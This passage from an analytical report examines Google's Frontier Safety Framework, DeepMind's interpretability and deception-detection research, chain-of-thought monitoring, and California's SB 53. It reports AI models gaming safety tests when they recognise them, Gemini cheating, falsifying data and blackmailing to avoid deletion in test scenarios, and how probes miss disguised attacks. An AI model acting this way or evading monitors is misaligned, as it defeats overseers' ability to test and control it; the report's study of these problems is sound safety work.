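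That conclusion is reasonable for difficult tasks, but the two measures cannot show whether a readable transcript leaves something out. The study therefore gives less assurance about deception that requires little reasoning.

Google did not include the interpretability check on written reasoning that Shah and colleagues had suggested. Its evidence on the chain of thought came from the text itself and from what it knew about the training process.

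### The tests that could trigger a safety case

Version 3.0 set no risk acceptance criteria for instrumental reasoning, so Gemini 3 Pro's result on it had little formal effect on the model's release. The ML R&D levels mattered more because they could trigger a safety case, and Google described its tests for them as the more mature way to manage misalignment risk.

For these levels it used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning tasks that take a skilled person several hours each. One of them asks the model to speed up a training program without changing the model that the program produces. Google left out two tasks because they require internet access. It scored the others with the formula:

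score = (y − s) / (r − s)

Here, y is the model's result, s is the result of a poor but working solution the model is given at the start, and r is the result of a good reference solution written by a person. A score of 0 means the model did not improve on the starting solution, and a score of 1 means it matched the reference solution.

The best runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0.5 and 1.25, and Deep Think averaged 0.96. Google still considered both models below the alert threshold, which it had set above human performance. It argued that the tasks were unusually easy for AI because they were short and required little background knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the others, which left its overall score well below the threshold.

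Setting the bar above human performance makes sense if the tests are much easier than real research. But RE-Bench does not measure how much a model speeds up work inside Google, which is what the lower ML R&D level covers. Google inferred from test scores whether each model had reached that level. It wrote "likely no" for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think and "no" for Gemini 3 Pro, although its reasoning was much the same. It reasoned that a model too weak to automate research is also too weak to accelerate it substantially. That may not always hold, since a tool can make a team much faster without being able to replace anyone on it.

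### Gemini 4 Argon

By October 2026 Google had adopted a much broader approach. The section on loss of control in the Gemini 4 Argon report is about 30 pages long, longer than the entire 25-page Gemini 3 Pro report. It contains three assessments in addition to the results for the Framework's thresholds.

The first covers AI research and looks at more than the model's test scores. Google found that some parts of AI research and development were becoming automated, with people still involved, but it found no significant acceleration from end to end. These findings are closer to what the ML R&D levels are about than a score on a handful of short tasks, because they concern the whole research process. They also suggest why a single threshold can be hard to apply, since a company may automate one part of its research while the overall pace depends on another.

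Another assessment covers the overall risk of losing control and states the key assumptions behind its findings, so readers can consider what would happen if one were false. This answers part of the reviewers' criticism of the earlier safety case, which did not state important assumptions about oversight and the model's surroundings. Google also lists AI control, including monitoring and prevention, among Argon's safeguards, so the report covers the defences around the model as well as its abilities.

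The third concerns alignment and includes tests for specification gaming, cheating and overreach. A model games a specification when it satisfies the wording of a task in a way its developers did not intend, and it overreaches when it exceeds its permissions. Testers can observe both without knowing the model's aims, including in ordinary work where nobody has told the model to misbehave. These tests therefore usefully supplement those that instruct a model to act deceptively.

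## What DeepMind's interpretability research could supply

At Level 2, people can no longer tell from a model's outputs whether it is undermining human control. An interpretability method that could tell them would have to detect deception without relying on written reasoning, and keep working on a model that may be trying to hide its aims. It would also need a known error rate, because a safety case has to show how much the method misses. Since 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team has found that simple probes can detect some properties well from a model's activations, with little compute. Nobody has yet measured how often such a probe would catch a model that was strategically deceiving people.

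### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a form of the dictionary learning described earlier. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network with two halves. The encoder turns a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Training minimises a loss of roughly this form:

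loss = (size of h − ĥ)² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in the list)

Here, h is the original list of activations, ĥ is the rebuilt version, and λ sets how strongly training favours zeros in the encoded list. Each entry in that list is called a latent, and one might represent deception.

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the latents with, so in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the latents were useful in practice for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's small open models, and tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test prompts included jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safety training) that were not in the training data, and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the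 words in a dangerous instruction.

The autoencoders did worse on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected them to do better, because a classifier limited to a few clear concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

| Classifier | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Perfect | Ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 99.9% of the time |
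| A single latent | Could not fit the training data | Worse than the linear probe, though close in some cases |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the rebuilt activations | Slightly worse | Lower by about 0.04 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

The last row suggests that the autoencoder discards information that the probe needs. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

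The autoencoders did help the researchers find a mistake in their data. One latent separated the two kinds of prompt very well, but it was responding to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. Correcting this probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are valuable for this kind of discovery. They say the method may be worse at acting on a concept that researchers have already chosen, but is good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. That would be more useful to an auditor searching for a hidden aim than to someone building a monitor.

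Other tests support the negative result. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could match sparse autoencoders even at spotting poor data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data in which the true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore score well on variation explained, the usual measure of accuracy, and still miss most of the true features.

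Google DeepMind's team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The March 2025 experiment tested for harmful intent in prompts rather than deception by the model, so it did not settle whether linear probes or sparse autoencoders would be better for Level 2. But Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues noted that Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, had also found linear probes better than autoencoders at detecting deceptive behaviour.

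### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how, by late 2025, the interpretability team had moved away from seeking a near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. The team was disappointed by the progress of that work, including its own, and found that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act as agents. It now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

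Its main example comes from Anthropic. When that company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers used steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs:

h′ = h − αv

In this formula, v is a direction in the activations that corresponds to recognising a test, and α sets the strength of the change. The researchers found the best v by comparing the activations on two prompts. When they subtracted it, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time.

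This is the clearest case so far of interpretability changing the result of a safety test on a leading model. It is weaker as a measurement, because some of the 8% may be a side effect of the steering. The result also depended on the model behaving differently when it noticed a test, and on researchers already suspecting that it did.

Evaluation awareness is no longer a problem confined to one model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often wrote that it was being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most open-weight models almost never say they suspect a test in scenarios designed to tempt them into misbehaviour. Its researchers used probes and steering to look for unstated awareness, which a monitor reading the text would miss.

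Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* (2026) examines Gemini's behaviour in three sets of artificial scenarios. In one, Gemini had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints but could cheat by opening the file that contained it. In another, it could avoid deletion only by blackmailing an employee. A second AI model read Gemini's full reasoning and judged what Gemini thought was happening. Gemini behaved better than usual when it suspected a trap or a safety test, but worse when it took the scenario for a puzzle or role-play. It described one situation that called for falsifying data as "an incredibly clever puzzle".

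The researchers found associations but did not show that Gemini's beliefs about the scenarios caused its behaviour. They still concluded that such tests often give neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much a model will misbehave in real use. This matters for version 3.1 of the Framework, which allows Google to accept a model's risk if the company finds dangerous tendencies very unlikely. A probe for what a model believes about its situation could help Google interpret the tests behind such a finding, even if it could not detect deception directly.

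The team also investigates suspicious behaviour after it happens, a practice it calls model forensics. In July 2026, Google DeepMind reported one case in which a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself was actually responding to ambiguous instructions.

### Probes in Gemini

The team's most practical result is a set of probes that informed the ones Google now runs in Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when a user was asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. This was difficult because they trained the probes on short prompts, but real prompts can run to about a million tokens (words or fragments of words).

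A standard linear probe scores each token and takes the average, which works badly when the harmful part is short. If 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 each score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is about 0.0001. Taking the highest score instead gives 1, but then a single misleading token in a harmless prompt can set off an alarm. As a compromise, the researchers had the probe average the scores within each stretch of ten tokens and report the highest average.

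| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe using the average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Probe using only the highest scores | 0% | 44.0% | 3.9% | 21.9% |
| The chosen compromise | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. On that measure, the chosen probe came close to a full language model at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. In a combined system, the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This system had a lower error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlapped, and it cost about a fiftieth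 as much as using Flash on everything.

The column on disguised attacks is the most relevant to Level 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each of these attacks as a story, and the chosen probe missed more than two in five of them. Kramár and colleagues wrote that their methods did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

Detecting attacks in users' prompts, as these probes do, is also easier than detecting deception would be. The model whose activations the probes use has no part in the attack, whereas a deceptive model would itself produce the activations used to detect its deception. Kramár and colleagues left probes on the model's outputs for future work.

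### Why nobody knows the error rate

Kramár and colleagues could tabulate errors because cybersecurity experts had labelled the attacks. No comparable labelled examples exist for strategic deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that this lack is the main obstacle to progress on detecting such deception.

They define strategic deception as systematically trying to create a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Much misleading behaviour does not meet that definition. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. By contrast, a poker player who bluffs is thinking about the opponent's beliefs and would act differently if those beliefs changed. Researchers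 have trained a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, but it is probably more like the dog, responding to a cue without considering what the user believes. A probe that detects this behaviour might therefore miss deception by a model that plans.

Language models rarely deceive people in their normal role as assistants, so researchers often tell them to play a character who has a reason to lie. This makes it unclear whether the model is trying to mislead anyone or just playing the part. Instructions can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, they found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming this. If Gemini had come to believe it, its denial of being Gemini was a mistake, and a lie detector should not flag it.

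Researchers can avoid some of these problems by labelling only cases where the model writes down its intention to deceive. That is reasonable for current models, but it defeats the purpose at Level 2. A probe tested on such cases might have learned to recognise written talk of deception, and its score would not show whether it would work on a model that did not write its intention down.

Researchers could also look for statements the model believes to be false, as the probe in *Telling FIBS* does. False statements are much easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes, which is hardest when a model keeps up a lie under questioning.

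Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that nobody can currently test whether probes trained on simple lies would detect strategic deception. They do not claim that the probes would fail, but they say a company would want evidence that they work before it paused a deployment because of one. The situation had changed little by July 2026, when Google DeepMind described evaluations that could withstand deceptive alignment as "hugely important" but seemingly "very intractable".

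### How many alarms would be real

Even a probe with known error rates would raise mostly false alarms if deception were rare, but a company could reduce their share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents at a company carry out a million tasks and deceive their overseers in 100 of them. A probe catches 90% of the deceptive tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. If r is the share of tasks that involve deception, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

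(r × h) / (r × h + (1 − r) × f)

With r = 0.0001, h = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the answer is about 0.9%. The company could choose a stricter cut-off or pass the alarms to another monitor, again with invented error rates:

| Arrangement | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| A stricter cut-off, with 60% caught and 0.01% wrongly flagged | 60 | 100 | 38% |
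| The original probe, then a monitor that catches 90% and wrongly flags 1% | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| The same, but the monitor wrongly flags half of the honest tasks that the probe flagged | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the probe and the monitor wrongly flag the same honest tasks. A second method helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, but hardly at all if both make the same mistakes. This is a good reason to combine a probe with a monitor that reads text, since they use different evidence.

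The example also shows why the missing hit rate is a problem. If the probe caught only 30% of the deceptive tasks, it would raise 10,029 alarms instead of 10,089. The company would probably not notice the difference and would still believe that the probe caught 90%.

### One layer among several

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team. In a May 2025 post written in a personal capacity, he responded to a common argument for interpretability that he had once accepted. According to this argument, only interpretability can show whether a sophisticated deceptive model is aligned, because such a model can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking its internal computation would be much harder. An essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prompted the post. Amodei hoped that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks,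 which they can currently discover only by trial and error.

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, objected that this argument holds the two approaches to different standards. It accounts for the weaknesses of judging a model by its behaviour but omits equally deep ones in interpretability. A model stores more concepts than it has separate activations for, so the concepts overlap, and the best tools for separating them leave errors. Researchers may find evidence of a deceptive mechanism, but proving there is none is far harder, because they might have missed it. Nanda asked whether ruling one out would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

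He concluded that neither approach would give highly reliable protection, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, against AI far more capable than people. He thought interpretability was still worth having as "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy". He rated chain-of-thought monitoring as an easier gain for the powerful but less extreme systems that would come first. He also suggested questioning many copies of a model separately to look for inconsistencies, and editing a model's reasoning so that it believes it has ruled out being tested. He said he was unsure of his forecast, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might find something new.

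*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a researcher at OpenAI, makes the fullest case for expecting more from interpretability. It compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, and the results can mislead. Someone who can step through the whole program often discovers assumptions they did not know they had made and that turn out to be wrong. The argument is strongest for scheming, where outward behaviour is least useful for telling the possible explanations apart. The researcher also argues that developers who do not know why a safeguard works cannot tell when it will stop working, and that understanding the mechanism is more likely to carry over to new kinds of model.

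Some progress supports this. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour in a small model. The OpenAI researcher's group later explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it used new models trained to be easy to understand. According to the post, every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

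A reader's comment on Nanda's post may be the better reply to his claim that the two approaches are equally flawed. Companies work much harder to make a product's answers look friendly than researchers do with the models they build for experiments. A commercial model's answers may therefore be a worse guide to its aims than laboratory results suggest, while its activations have been under less pressure to look good. Activations would lose that advantage if developers trained against the probes.

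Another reader proposed a way round the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. A commenter replied that existing explanations cover perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they try to explain. Nanda's view is therefore better supported for a model that reaches Level 2 in the next few years. The ambitious programme might eventually meet all the requirements for Level 2, but it has so far worked on small models, while probes already run on Gemini.

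Some newer tools fall between the two positions. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text, and presents such methods as a way to detect dishonest reasoning. These translations could be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Nanda and colleagues have built WorkspaceBench to measure such errors. Its 3,356 questions test how well a tool reads the intermediate steps of a model's computation.

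### How long written reasoning will stay useful

How soon Google needs any of this depends on how long chain-of-thought monitoring keeps working. Google DeepMind's safety team has been fairly optimistic about monitoring. In its July 2026 summary, the team accepted that written reasoning is often unfaithful on easy tasks, but expected many of the most worrying kinds of sabotage to be too hard for a model to carry out without writing its reasoning down.

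Results from September 2026 show how much a monitor can gain from reading an agent's reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* includes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looked for sabotage in the records of other agents. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases, it caught 99% of the sabotage when it could read the agents' reasoning and actions, but 54% when it could read only their actions.

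The main finding of the same work is less comforting. The researchers estimated the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time with no written reasoning. The estimate was 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and probably between 15 and 40 minutes for Astra, in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes on mathematics. Earlier in 2026 the researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

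The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of problems, which left too few hard ones to show where its ability ends. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed it would fail them all. This reduced the central estimate from 150 minutes to about 19. The direction of change is much clearer than the exact figure. In a separate comparison, Nanda found that Astra could do 7.2 arithmetic steps in sequence before producing any text, compared with 4.1 for the next best models.

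These results also weaken the argument that a Transformer's fixed stack of layers forces it to write out long reasoning. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has said that the depth of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports that Astra can handle reasoning tasks about seven times as long as GPT-4 can when neither model writes out its steps. Some of the gap may come from statistical shortcuts that let Astra predict an answer without doing every step. Even so, a developer cannot assume that a model of modest depth has to write out its reasoning.

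Readers of the September estimate disagreed about what it meant for safety. One believed a few minutes of silent thought were enough for a model to consider escaping and choose harmless-looking ways to explore the idea, and that it could do this many times during a long task. Another found the trend extremely concerning but replied that even an hour would not be enough to evade good monitors or plan an escape, provided companies were competent. The second view fits the evidence better for now, since long and difficult sabotage should still leave traces in the text, but the margin is shrinking several years ahead of the forecast.

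New model designs could remove readable reasoning altogether. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma produces text through many rounds of revision, and passes lists of numbers from one round to the next along with the words. If nobody can interpret those numbers, the model could reason at length without anyone being able to follow it. The company has studied how transparent the model is, and in July 2026 it called preparing for models without readable reasoning "a key goal" of its interpretability work. It did not expect interpretability alone to replace monitoring of written reasoning. If written reasoning stops being useful, Google DeepMind expects to rely next on AI control, which limits what a model can do and checks its actions.

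## Whether Google can be held to the text

If a monitor can no longer follow a model's reasoning and researchers have no good substitute, Google will have to decide whether to keep using the model. The framework's provisions on misalignment cover only part of that decision. It also depends heavily on general clauses about halting work, following other companies and revising the text, and on whether anyone outside Google can enforce them. Since January 2026, a California law has required large AI developers to comply with their own published frameworks, though developers can still rewrite those frameworks. European rules also impose some duties that Google has no power to change.

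### From a hold to an approval

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Google "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add protocols | The response plan "may involve" a hold | No hold clause; deployment at the misuse and ML R&D levels needs internal approval | No hold clause; the approval rule also covers the stealth threshold |
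| Other companies | No condition | Adoption "may depend" on what they do | Condition removed | Condition removed |
| Revision | Periodic review | Periodic review | "Updated at least once a year" | "Reviewed at least once a year" |
| Who decides | Nobody named | Three councils named as examples | An "appropriate governance function" | An "appropriate governance function" |

Version 1.0 let Google add protocols, such as a more precise test, instead of imposing a hold. Either response had to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security and that Google did not deploy a model at a CCL without appropriate safeguards. A new test could therefore replace a hold only if it showed that the model was still below the threshold. In version 2.0, Google made the hold optional and removed the required outcome from the clause.

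The approval rule in the later versions can be as strict as a hold, because the model stays unreleased until someone accepts the risk. The main loss is that a hold under version 1.0 could have stopped the training of a dangerous model, while under version 3.1 Google can keep developing a model whose deployment safeguards are inadequate. Google makes adequate security a condition of acceptable risk during development, but does not say that it would stop training if security fell short. In describing its process in version 3.0, Google expected to "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risk, but it deleted "reliably" in version 3.1.

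Google has held back a model even though the Framework has no clause requiring it to. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google announced on 30 September 2026 that it would keep Gemini 4 Argon from the general public for the time being. Google's report on Argon lists a trusted-access programme called Fairwind among the model's safeguards. The decision is evidence that the company will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety, but it is weaker evidence that the Framework binds the company, because the Framework leaves such decisions to Google's own judgement of the risk.

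### Following other companies

In version 2.0, Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This caveat applied to the whole document, so Google could have cited a competitor's inaction as a reason not to monitor a model at Instrumental Reasoning Level 1.

Google argued that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer applies them. This is reasonable for safeguards against the theft of model weights, because strong security at Google prevents little harm if a thief can easily steal an equally capable model from another company. The argument is much weaker for deception, because a model that sabotages Google's systems does damage there whatever other companies do.

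The condition disappeared in version 3.0, but comparisons with other companies remain in the rules for accepting risk. At the stealth threshold in version 3.1, Google must judge that its security is adequate, and it can do so on the ground that other models with similar capabilities have the same level of security. If three companies all protect comparable models badly, each could cite the other two to justify its own security. Google doesn't have to use this ground, and there is no equivalent for the monitoring and other deployment safeguards at that threshold. Competitors' behaviour therefore affects the provisions on deception less than it did in version 2.0.

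### Who decides inside Google

Version 2.0 is the only version that names decision-makers. When a model reached an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to approve the response plan. Google gave three examples: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. It did not say who sat on them or which would make the final decision.

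The short governance section in version 3.1 names no one, as the GovAI researcher objected.

Not naming the approving body makes the approval rule much harder to check. If the text required approval from the AGI Safety Council, an employee or investigator could ask whether that council had met and what it had decided. An "appropriate governance function" could be a board committee or a single manager, and Google decides which is appropriate. There is a practical reason to leave out the name, because companies reorganise their committees and the document could soon become inaccurate.

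Google promises to assess each year whether the Framework is still adequate and whether the company has adhered to it, and corporate governance bodies will review the result. This could produce a useful record of missed tests or late approvals, but Google does not promise to publish it.

### Disputes while the promises were voluntary

Google had also made a firmer promise outside the Framework when it joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges by AI companies, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. They also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, but no regulator could penalise a company for breaking them.

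The best-known dispute about Google's adherence concerned openness. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, in what it called an experimental release, and published the first model card about three weeks later. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

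Both sides had a point, since a company can test a model thoroughly and still leave the public unable to judge it for three weeks. But version 2.0 of the Framework contained no promise to publish test results, so the delay did not violate it.

Independent ratings give Google middling marks in an industry that generally scores poorly. Stelling and colleagues gave it 22% for safeguards against loss of control, the second-highest score among twelve companies. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, gave Google DeepMind a C overall in its December 2025 AI Safety Index, and gave no company better than a D for existential safety. These ratings can embarrass a company but do not oblige it to change anything.

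### What California's law requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) changed the legal position. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law's main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and belong to a group with annual revenue above $500 million.

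Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The duty to comply makes a company's own promises legally binding. Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to meet their obligations, but Google appears to rely on the Framework, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. If so, a careless sentence in the Framework can have legal consequences.

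The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
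- a model evading the control of its developer or user

California law requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal governance. Another is the risk from internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Google must therefore describe how it handles the problem that version 2.0 called deceptive alignment. The law does not prescribe a method or mention interpretability.

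When it releases a new frontier model, the company must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A three-week delay like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro would now probably break the law. Calling a release experimental would excuse the delay only if Google had shared the model primarily to develop or evaluate it.

A company that breaks any of these rules, including by failing to follow its own framework, faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. For the smallest company covered by the main duties, the maximum penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. For Google it is negligible, so any deterrence would come mainly from bad publicity and the evidence a lawsuit might uncover.

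### How freely Google can change the text

A developer must review its framework every year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It does not need permission, and the law doesn't prohibit weaker commitments. Google could replace "will" with "may" throughout the section on misalignment, explain why, and then comply with the new version.

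SB 53 probably explains one of the edits in version 3.1. In version 3.0, Google wrote that the Framework "will be updated" at least once a year. Under SB 53, a year without an update could have counted as a failure to follow its own framework. Google now promises a yearly review instead, which matches the law much more closely. This is also more sensible, because a company should not have to change a document that is working well.

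It is harder to tell whether Google complied with the rule on justifications when it deleted Instrumental Reasoning Level 2. Version 3.1 appeared after the law took effect, and its list of changes does not mention the deletion. Google could argue that the deletion was not material, since version 3.0 described the whole section as illustrative. A critic could reply that the public should be told about the removal of the only threshold for models that defeat monitoring. The law does not define "material" or specify how detailed a justification must be.

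### Two sentences under the law

In version 3.0, Google described work already under way, writing that it was "actively researching approaches" to models at Level 2. It set itself a duty in version 3.1, which says it "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" once a model reaches the threshold for stealth and situational awareness.

| | Active research (3.0) | Periodic assessments (3.1) |
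|---|---|---|
| Type of sentence | A statement of fact | A duty with a condition |
| Period in force under SB 53 | 1 January to 17 April 2026 | Since 17 April 2026 |
| Clearest breach | Google was doing no such research | Google finds that a model has reached the threshold and never assesses the risk |
| Main difficulty for a prosecutor | Almost any relevant project makes the statement true | Google decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and how often to assess it |

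The sentence on research required almost nothing of Google. Google's legal risk came from a separate rule that bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about carrying out their frameworks. If Google had closed every relevant project and kept the sentence, the Attorney General might have had a case, though the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Google DeepMind's published work on AI control and interpretability would also have made it very hard to show that no research was taking place. The law could not have required that research to succeed or prevented Google from deleting the sentence, which Google did three and a half months after the law took effect.

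Google could breach the Framework's sentence on periodic assessments. Suppose its testers conclude in March that they can no longer rule out a model seriously undermining human control. Google deploys the model on its internal security systems and has produced no misalignment assessment by the following March. That would violate the Framework on any reading of "periodic". It would also break the separate rule that a governance function must find the remaining risk acceptable before high-risk internal use. That rule is easier to enforce because it has a definite deadline.

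A poor assessment would be much harder to challenge than a missing one, because Google chooses what evidence to consider. Google could also avoid the duty by finding that the model had not reached the threshold, and the Framework contains no pass mark for checking that finding.

Google might raise the more technical defence that the sentence on assessments falls outside the part of the document that California enforces. The law defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, while Google uses this threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. The argument is not very convincing, because Google's definition of the threshold sets no upper limit on the harm, and a model that evades its overseers meets the law's definition of catastrophic risk if the potential damage is large enough. Until a court decides, though, the legal status of the TCLs is less certain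 than that of the CCLs.

### How a breach would come to light

The Attorney General cannot act on a breach that nobody discovers. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could show officials that Google had stopped assessing a model, but outside researchers would not see them because they are exempt from public records requests.

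The law also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Google cannot retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General that the company has broken the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it has. This may be the most useful provision for dealing with misalignment, because these employees would know whether the company had skipped an assessment or ignored its result.

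Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count as an incident, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Other losses of control count only if they cause death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk has led to harm.

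SB 53 did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI's AI, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A Google model could likewise escape its restrictions and enter another company's systems without Google having to report it, if nobody was hurt and the incident did not meet the test for deception.

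*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends the law's basic approach. Developers hold much of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own safeguards while it gathers evidence and checks their claims. Premature rules might lock in methods that do not work, which is a real danger for interpretability because its tools change so quickly. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But the report leaves open how detailed companies' frameworks should be, and without more detail an official can do little with a word like "periodic".

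California may soon go further. In November 2026 a state report recommended that the government set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown. CBS News reported in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) that the Attorney General and a state senator introduced a bill soon afterwards to slow AI development. Baseline standards would close the largest gap in SB 53, because a company could no longer escape a duty by editing its own document.

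### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act already obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Google signed a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that gives signatories one way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A signatory's legal duties come from the Act, so leaving the code would not remove them.

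METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, shows what the code means in practice. Its imaginary developer always assesses four risks. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, possibly because of misalignment or deception. Google used almost the same words when it announced version 3.0 of its framework, two months after the code appeared.

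The template is more specific than version 3.1 on several points that matter for deception:

| Subject | METR's template | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat assessments | At least every six months for the most capable models on the market, with some exceptions | "Periodic" at the stealth threshold |
| Higher thresholds | At least one beyond current models for each risk, with an estimate of when models may reach it | Two ML R&D levels above the stealth threshold, with no estimated dates |
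| Outside evaluators | Access to reasoning traces and to versions with minimal safeguards, with some exceptions | Outside experts take part "as needed" |

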